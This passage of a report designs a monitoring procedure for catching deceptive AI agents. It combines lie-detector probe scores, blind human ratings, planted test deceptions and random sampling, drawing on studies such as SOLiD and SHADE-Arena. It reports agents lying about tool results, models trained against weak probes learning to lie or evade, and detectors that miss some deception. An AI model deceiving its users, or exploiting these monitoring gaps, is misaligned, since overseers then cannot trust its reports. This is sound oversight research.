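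The average loss is less certain than the gain over people alone. Recchia and colleagues point out that the analysis found no overall effect among the studies from 2022 and 2023. The comparison is also harsh, because it uses whichever of the two turned out better, which an organisation often has to guess beforehand.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same loss in an October 2026 update that covers only generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone, and in those the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some figures may be wrong. The update also excludes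 simple classifiers, and most probes are simple classifiers, so the older analysis is closer to the company's situation.

In the update, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. Other features of those experiments might explain the difference, but the result is a reason to try procedures that give the detector and the reviewer separate jobs.

### Rating first, then combining by formula

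In the simplest procedure, the reviewer records a suspicion rating before seeing the detector's score, and a formula takes a weighted sum of the two. The formula has to use this original rating even if the reviewer later revises it. In the experiment with witness statements, most of the benefit of judging first disappeared once people saw the AI's wrong assessment and could change their answers.

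*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) gives some evidence that a formula combines human and AI judgments better than people do. Participants were paid to judge online whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, and were shown an AI system's probability for each one. They were right 73.3% of the time, while a formula fitted to the AI's probabilities and the participants' own answers was right 75.3% of the time. Since the participants had all the information the formula had, they must have lost those two percentage points by combining it badly. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the loss almost entirely to participants' overconfidence in what they had found out for themselves.

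These participants had seen the AI's probability before they answered, so the experiment did not test blind ratings. It also did not cover the risk that reviewers exaggerate their opinions because they know a formula will dilute them. Agarwal and colleagues give such strategic reporting as one reason they left procedures of this type out of their own designs. The company can check for exaggeration by measuring how often a reviewer's most extreme ratings turn out to be right.

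### The hybrid confirmation tree

The procedure that Berger and colleagues call a hybrid confirmation tree needs no weights. A person and an AI system judge the case separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

The researchers reconstructed the tree from ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, rather than running it live, by pairing people who had judged the same case without help. In all ten datasets, the tree was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall. When correct advice contradicted someone's first judgment, they adopted it only 34% of the time, whereas a tie-breaker sided with the AI in 71% of such cases. The tree did worse when the AI was wrong, because tie-breakers went against the AI only 47% of the time, while people shown wrong advice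 rejected it 80% of the time. But the AI was right in 77% of cases, so the tree was still more accurate overall.

The tree depends on people who can do the task. If people are right with probability p, the AI is right with probability q, and all three judgments are independent, then

accuracy of the tree = pq + p²(1 − q) + p(1 − p)q

For the fake hotel reviews that Lai and Tan used, p was 0.51 and q was 0.87. The formula gives about 69%, far below the AI alone, because a tie-breaker who guesses discards half of the AI's correct answers. The tree did worse than advice with an explanation in 3 of 16 comparisons, all on these reviews.

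The tree also needs a second reviewer in 22% to 49% of cases across the datasets. The company would need one far more often, because most of its alarms are false and its stronger reviewer would contradict about 75% of the alarms. With 1,000 readings a month, the company could use the tree on only the 570 highest-scoring transcripts, and its reviewers would uphold 28 deceptions and 217 false alarms. One reviewer who read the top 1,000 and gave an even-handed verdict on each would uphold the same 28 deceptions and 218 false alarms. The tree therefore gives the company almost no advantage, even if its two reviewers never make the same mistakes. It is better suited to a few serious cases, with a senior person as the tie-breaker.

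### Sending each case to the better judge

An organisation can choose one judge for each case instead of combining two judgments on every case. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues propose this for supervising AI systems and call it hybridization. People and AI raters work separately, and the organisation relies on whichever is more likely to be right about the case. For example, it might use the AI's answer only when the AI is confident.

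Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested giving an AI fact-checker's least confident cases to human raters, using 1,918 sentences that Gemini had written for users. The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and the raters' majority vote was correct on 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, however, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Giving people those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the confidence threshold after seeing which worked best, so the gain may be slightly overstated.

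Accuracy rose further, to 91.3%, when the raters could see the search results and quotations that the AI had found, but not its verdict. Showing them its verdict and confidence led them to rely on it too much. The company could similarly show reviewers the passage the detector reacted to and the relevant server logs, but not the score. The benefit may not last, because even the evidence stopped helping as raters gained practice.

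The gain from hybridization almost vanished on a wider set of tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected 1,886 questions on knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and deception. They left out one set that the AI found too easy and tested the method on 952 of the rest. The AI model, GPT-5-mini, was right 68.9% of the time and people 49.9%. The best version of hybridization reached 69.3%, 0.4 percentage points above the AI alone. The study was far too small to distinguish that gain from zero.

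On the three deception sets there was no gain at all:

| Test set | People | AI | Hybridization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Agenda | 83.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| SHADE-Arena | 42.2% | 57.8% | 57.8% |
| Web of Lies | 73.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% |

People and AI made different mistakes on the first two sets. In SHADE-Arena, people noticed warning signs familiar from everyday fraud, while the AI caught sabotage hidden in routine operations. But hybridization can only use such differences if there is a way to tell who is more likely to be right. The AI's confidence didn't provide one on the deception sets, where it separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (an AUROC of about 0.50), according to Xu and colleagues. Breaking the questions into smaller ones for people to answer made results worse, because the AI's smaller questions were about the topic of the conversation, such as gardening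 advice, and not about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

Xu and colleagues suggest probes as a better signal for deciding which cases people should judge. Their raters were members of the public and they tested only one small model, so other raters, or raters judging other models, might do better. A simpler signal is whether a claim can be checked. The company could let reviewers settle the cases where they have a record to check, and use the score to decide the rest.

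### Letting the detector choose what experts see

A detector can also be used only to select cases for expert review, without its score counting toward the verdict. FAR.AI studies this use in model training. Many companies train a model on judgments about which of two replies is better, and if a cheap judge believes plausible lies, the model will learn to lie. In SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors), a probe scores each reply, an expensive expert judges the replies the probe flags, and a cheap judge handles the rest.

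*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* reports how well this works with simulated judges. The cheap judge preferred an unflagged lie to the truth about 73% of the time, and the expert preferred a flagged lie about 12% of the time. After training with a probe that caught 99% of lies, 34% of replies from a 1-billion-parameter model were deceptive and undetected, compared with 14% from a 405-billion-parameter model. Models trained with probes that caught fewer lies generally lied more, as *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) also reported.

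The cost depends on false alarms, and those depended on whether the probe's training data matched the replies it had to judge. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* gives these rates for probes that catch 90% of lies. The last column applies them to the company's 99,900 honest transcripts:

| Probe | Honest replies flagged | False alarms the company would get |
|---|---|---|
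| Llama, matching training data | 0.3% | 300 |
| Llama, other training data | 3.7% to 14% | 3,700 to 14,000 |
| Qwen, matching training data | 1.9% | 1,900 |
| Qwen, other training data | 43% to 67% | 43,000 to 67,000 |

With a badly matched probe, the experts would have to read about half of all the material. Even with a well-matched probe, an overseer should expect worse results than these, because every comparison in the experiments was between a lie and a truthful reply, and the conversation always contained the facts that exposed the lie.

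A variant without the expert marks every flagged reply as bad. With probes that caught at least 90% of lies, it left undetected deception at roughly 10% to 20%, about as low as the full method. Treating every flag as proof might be acceptable in training, where rejecting an honest reply does little harm, but not for the company's agents, where it would punish 27 honest runs for every deceptive one.

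When deception is rare, finding examples of it to train and check the probe can use up most of the expert labels, according to *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*.

### Choosing a procedure from one experiment

There are too many possible procedures to test them all. Agarwal and colleagues narrow the choice using data from only one, in which people see the AI's probability and then decide. They measure V(x), the share of cases people get right when the displayed probability is x. An AI deciding alone is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. A person should decide where V(x) is higher than that, and the AI should decide where it is lower.

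In the first stage, 1,501 people made 45,030 judgments. When the AI's probability was 50%, they were right 62% of the time, clearly better than the AI's coin toss. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had copied it. From this curve the researchers predicted the accuracy of several procedures, then tested them on new participants:

| Procedure | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide without the AI | 68.9% |
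| People see the AI's probability and decide | 72.3% |
| The AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| The AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without help | 74.7% |
| The AI decides when confident, people see its probability and decide the rest | 74.9% |

All the predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the results. Dividing the cases produced nearly all the improvement, and showing people the AI's probability on the uncertain ones added almost nothing. When people had to decide every case, showing them one of three values, for likely false, uncertain or likely true, worked as well as showing them the exact probability.

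The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on the other cases in the queue. That held fairly well for fact-checking but may fail for rare deception, since people who seldom find a target become less willing to report one. The company would also have to minimize its own costs instead of maximizing accuracy. But it could then estimate the effect of a better detector without running another experiment on reviewers. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, the best procedure still sent people some cases, though a smaller share, and was negligibly better than letting the AI decide every case.

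### A complete procedure for the company

The company can read 1,000 transcripts a month. It rates each one it reads, and a formula then selects which transcripts to investigate. Investigating means checking the agent's claims against server logs, asking the user or running the task again.

| Transcripts in the monthly queue | Number | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Highest detector scores | 800 | Finding deception |
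| Random unflagged transcripts | 190 | Estimating what the detector misses |
| Planted deceptions | 10 | Measuring the reviewers' hit rate |

The 800 highest-scoring transcripts contain about 34 deceptions. The top 1,000 would contain about 37, so the company gives up about three a month to measure how well the system works.

The queue is in random order and shows no detector scores. Reviewers can guess that most of the transcripts are flagged, but if that makes them equally suspicious of every transcript, it does no harm, because the company subtracts each reviewer's average rating for honest transcripts. For each transcript, the reviewer notes whether any claim contradicts a tool's output, gives a suspicion rating from 0 to 100, and locks the rating. The software then reveals the detector's score and the formula's recommendation.

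For the stronger reviewer, the formula is the one derived earlier:

log odds = −10.0 + 2x₁ + 1.5x₂

Here x₁ is the score and x₂ the rating, both in standard deviations above the honest average. The company investigates when the odds of deception are higher than 1 to 200, which means log odds above −5.3.

Over a month, the formula clears about 244 of the 766 honest transcripts among the top 800 and sends 555 transcripts to investigation, 33 of them deceptive. It wrongly clears a deceptive transcript about every other month. If the company has time to investigate only 200, it should take those with the highest combined odds, which include 28 deceptions. Without the reviewers' ratings, the 200 with the highest detector scores would include only 18.

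Reviewers may override the formula in either direction. They can send any cleared transcript to investigation with a one-line reason. To dismiss a transcript that the formula marks for investigation, they must choose a reason from a short list, such as a company-arranged security test, and attach a record that the model could not have altered. A second reviewer confirms the record. The company allows about 30 dismissals a month.

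Any new reason for dismissal starts with a trial period, in which the reviewer records each dismissal, the company still investigates, and it counts how often the reviewer was right. The reviewer can use the reason to prevent an investigation only after 600 dismissals without an error, the number calculated earlier. From then on, the company investigates a random fifth of the dismissals made for that reason. At the monthly limit, 600 dismissals take 20 months. The company can expose a bad reason much sooner by planting deceptive transcripts that seem to fit it, such as one in which the agent wrote its own role-play instruction.

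Every quarter, the company compares all overrides with what it has since learned about those cases. Sending cleared transcripts to investigation was worthwhile if at least 1 in 200 of them proved deceptive. The company then refits the weights, counting each case from the random sample in proportion to the number of transcripts it represents. Without this correction, the refit would overstate the detector's accuracy, because the detector chose most of the cases.

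### How many random reviews are enough

It takes thousands of random checks to learn much about an event that happens once in 1,000 transcripts. After 1,000 checks, there is a 37% chance of having found no cases, and it takes 3,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. After 10,000, the company would typically have found about 10 cases, and the true rate could be anywhere from 1 in 2,100 to 1 in 540. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take about 96,000 checks, almost a full month's traffic.

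At 190 a month, 3,000 checks take 16 months. Deception is even rarer among unflagged transcripts, at about 1 in 1,500, so a purely random sample would find about one case every eight months.

The company can do better by sampling more heavily where it expects deception. Half of the deceptions occur in the 2,000 transcripts where a tool failed, and about 1 in 59 of the unflagged transcripts in that group is deceptive. If the company takes 95 of its 190 checks from there, it will find about 1.6 deceptions a month, each representing about 21 in the group. After a year, it could estimate that the detector misses between 20 and 50 deceptions a month in failed-tool transcripts. The company uses the other 95 checks to look for unexpected deception elsewhere, but a year without finding any would rule out only rates above about 1 in 380. It investigates all 190 transcripts, whatever the formula recommends,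 because a deception that fooled both the detector and the reader would otherwise count as honest.

Even this sample contains too few deceptions to measure hit rates, so the company also needs test cases it knows to be deceptive. Planting ten such transcripts a month gives 60 in half a year, enough to estimate the reviewers' hit rate to within about 10 percentage points. Planting more would teach reviewers to expect deception, which would inflate their measured hit rate. Ten a month raises the deceptive share of the queue only from 3.4% to 4.4%. The detector's output doesn't depend on how often it sees deception, so the company can run it on 400 known deceptions at once and estimate its hit rate to within 5 points.

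The best planted cases are confirmed deceptions from earlier months that the reviewer has not seen. But the company can only plant kinds of deception that somebody has already found or thought of. Although random checks are poor at measuring rates, they are the company's only routine chance to find unknown kinds that the detector doesn't flag.

### Objections

Each month the procedure takes 1,000 readings and about 745 investigations to find some 35 deceptions, or about 50 pieces of work for each one. That work is still worthwhile if missing a deception is as bad as 200 needless investigations, and a company that finds the workload too high should openly lower that 200-to-1 ratio. It could also use fewer readers by having an AI system predict their ratings. A commenter on the proposal by Bridgers and colleagues similarly argued that a human committee needn't meet if an AI can predict its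 verdict. Bridgers and colleagues replied that people would still have to check whether the predictions were accurate. The company would use the planted and random cases for that check.

Reviewers may resent having a formula overrule them. They can no longer dismiss an alarm because the transcript seems fine to them, which is the kind of override with the worst record. But they can still raise an alarm about anything, and the formula depends on their ratings. Judging before they see the detector's score may also keep them in practice. Berger and colleagues worry that people who always receive an AI's advice first will gradually lose the skill to judge it.

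It can also become unclear who is responsible for a missed deception. Berger and colleagues note that a human expert can be held legally and ethically accountable and an algorithm cannot, and in their tree a person approves every final choice. The company's procedure, however, clears 99,000 transcripts that nobody reads. Reviewers cannot fairly be held responsible for those, so a named manager has to be responsible for the threshold and the formula, while reviewers are responsible for their ratings and for the records that support their dismissals. This division is arguably clearer than making a reviewer responsible for "considering" a score.

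The most serious objection is that the company will have few confirmed outcomes to learn from. Some alarms may never be confirmed or ruled out. At the start, the company will have to take the formula's weights from test cases, and those weights may be wrong for its own traffic.

Suppose, too, that confirmed deceptions fall from 33 a month to one after the company adopts a new model. The new model may be honest, or the detector may not work on it. The company can't tell which from the flagged transcripts, but it can from its checks on failed-tool transcripts. If the new model deceives as often as the old one and the detector has stopped working, the company should find about seven deceptions in three months of these checks, compared with none if the model is honest. This works only if the new model still tends to deceive when tools fail. If it deceives in other situations that the detector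 also misses, the company could mistake it for an honest model for a long time.
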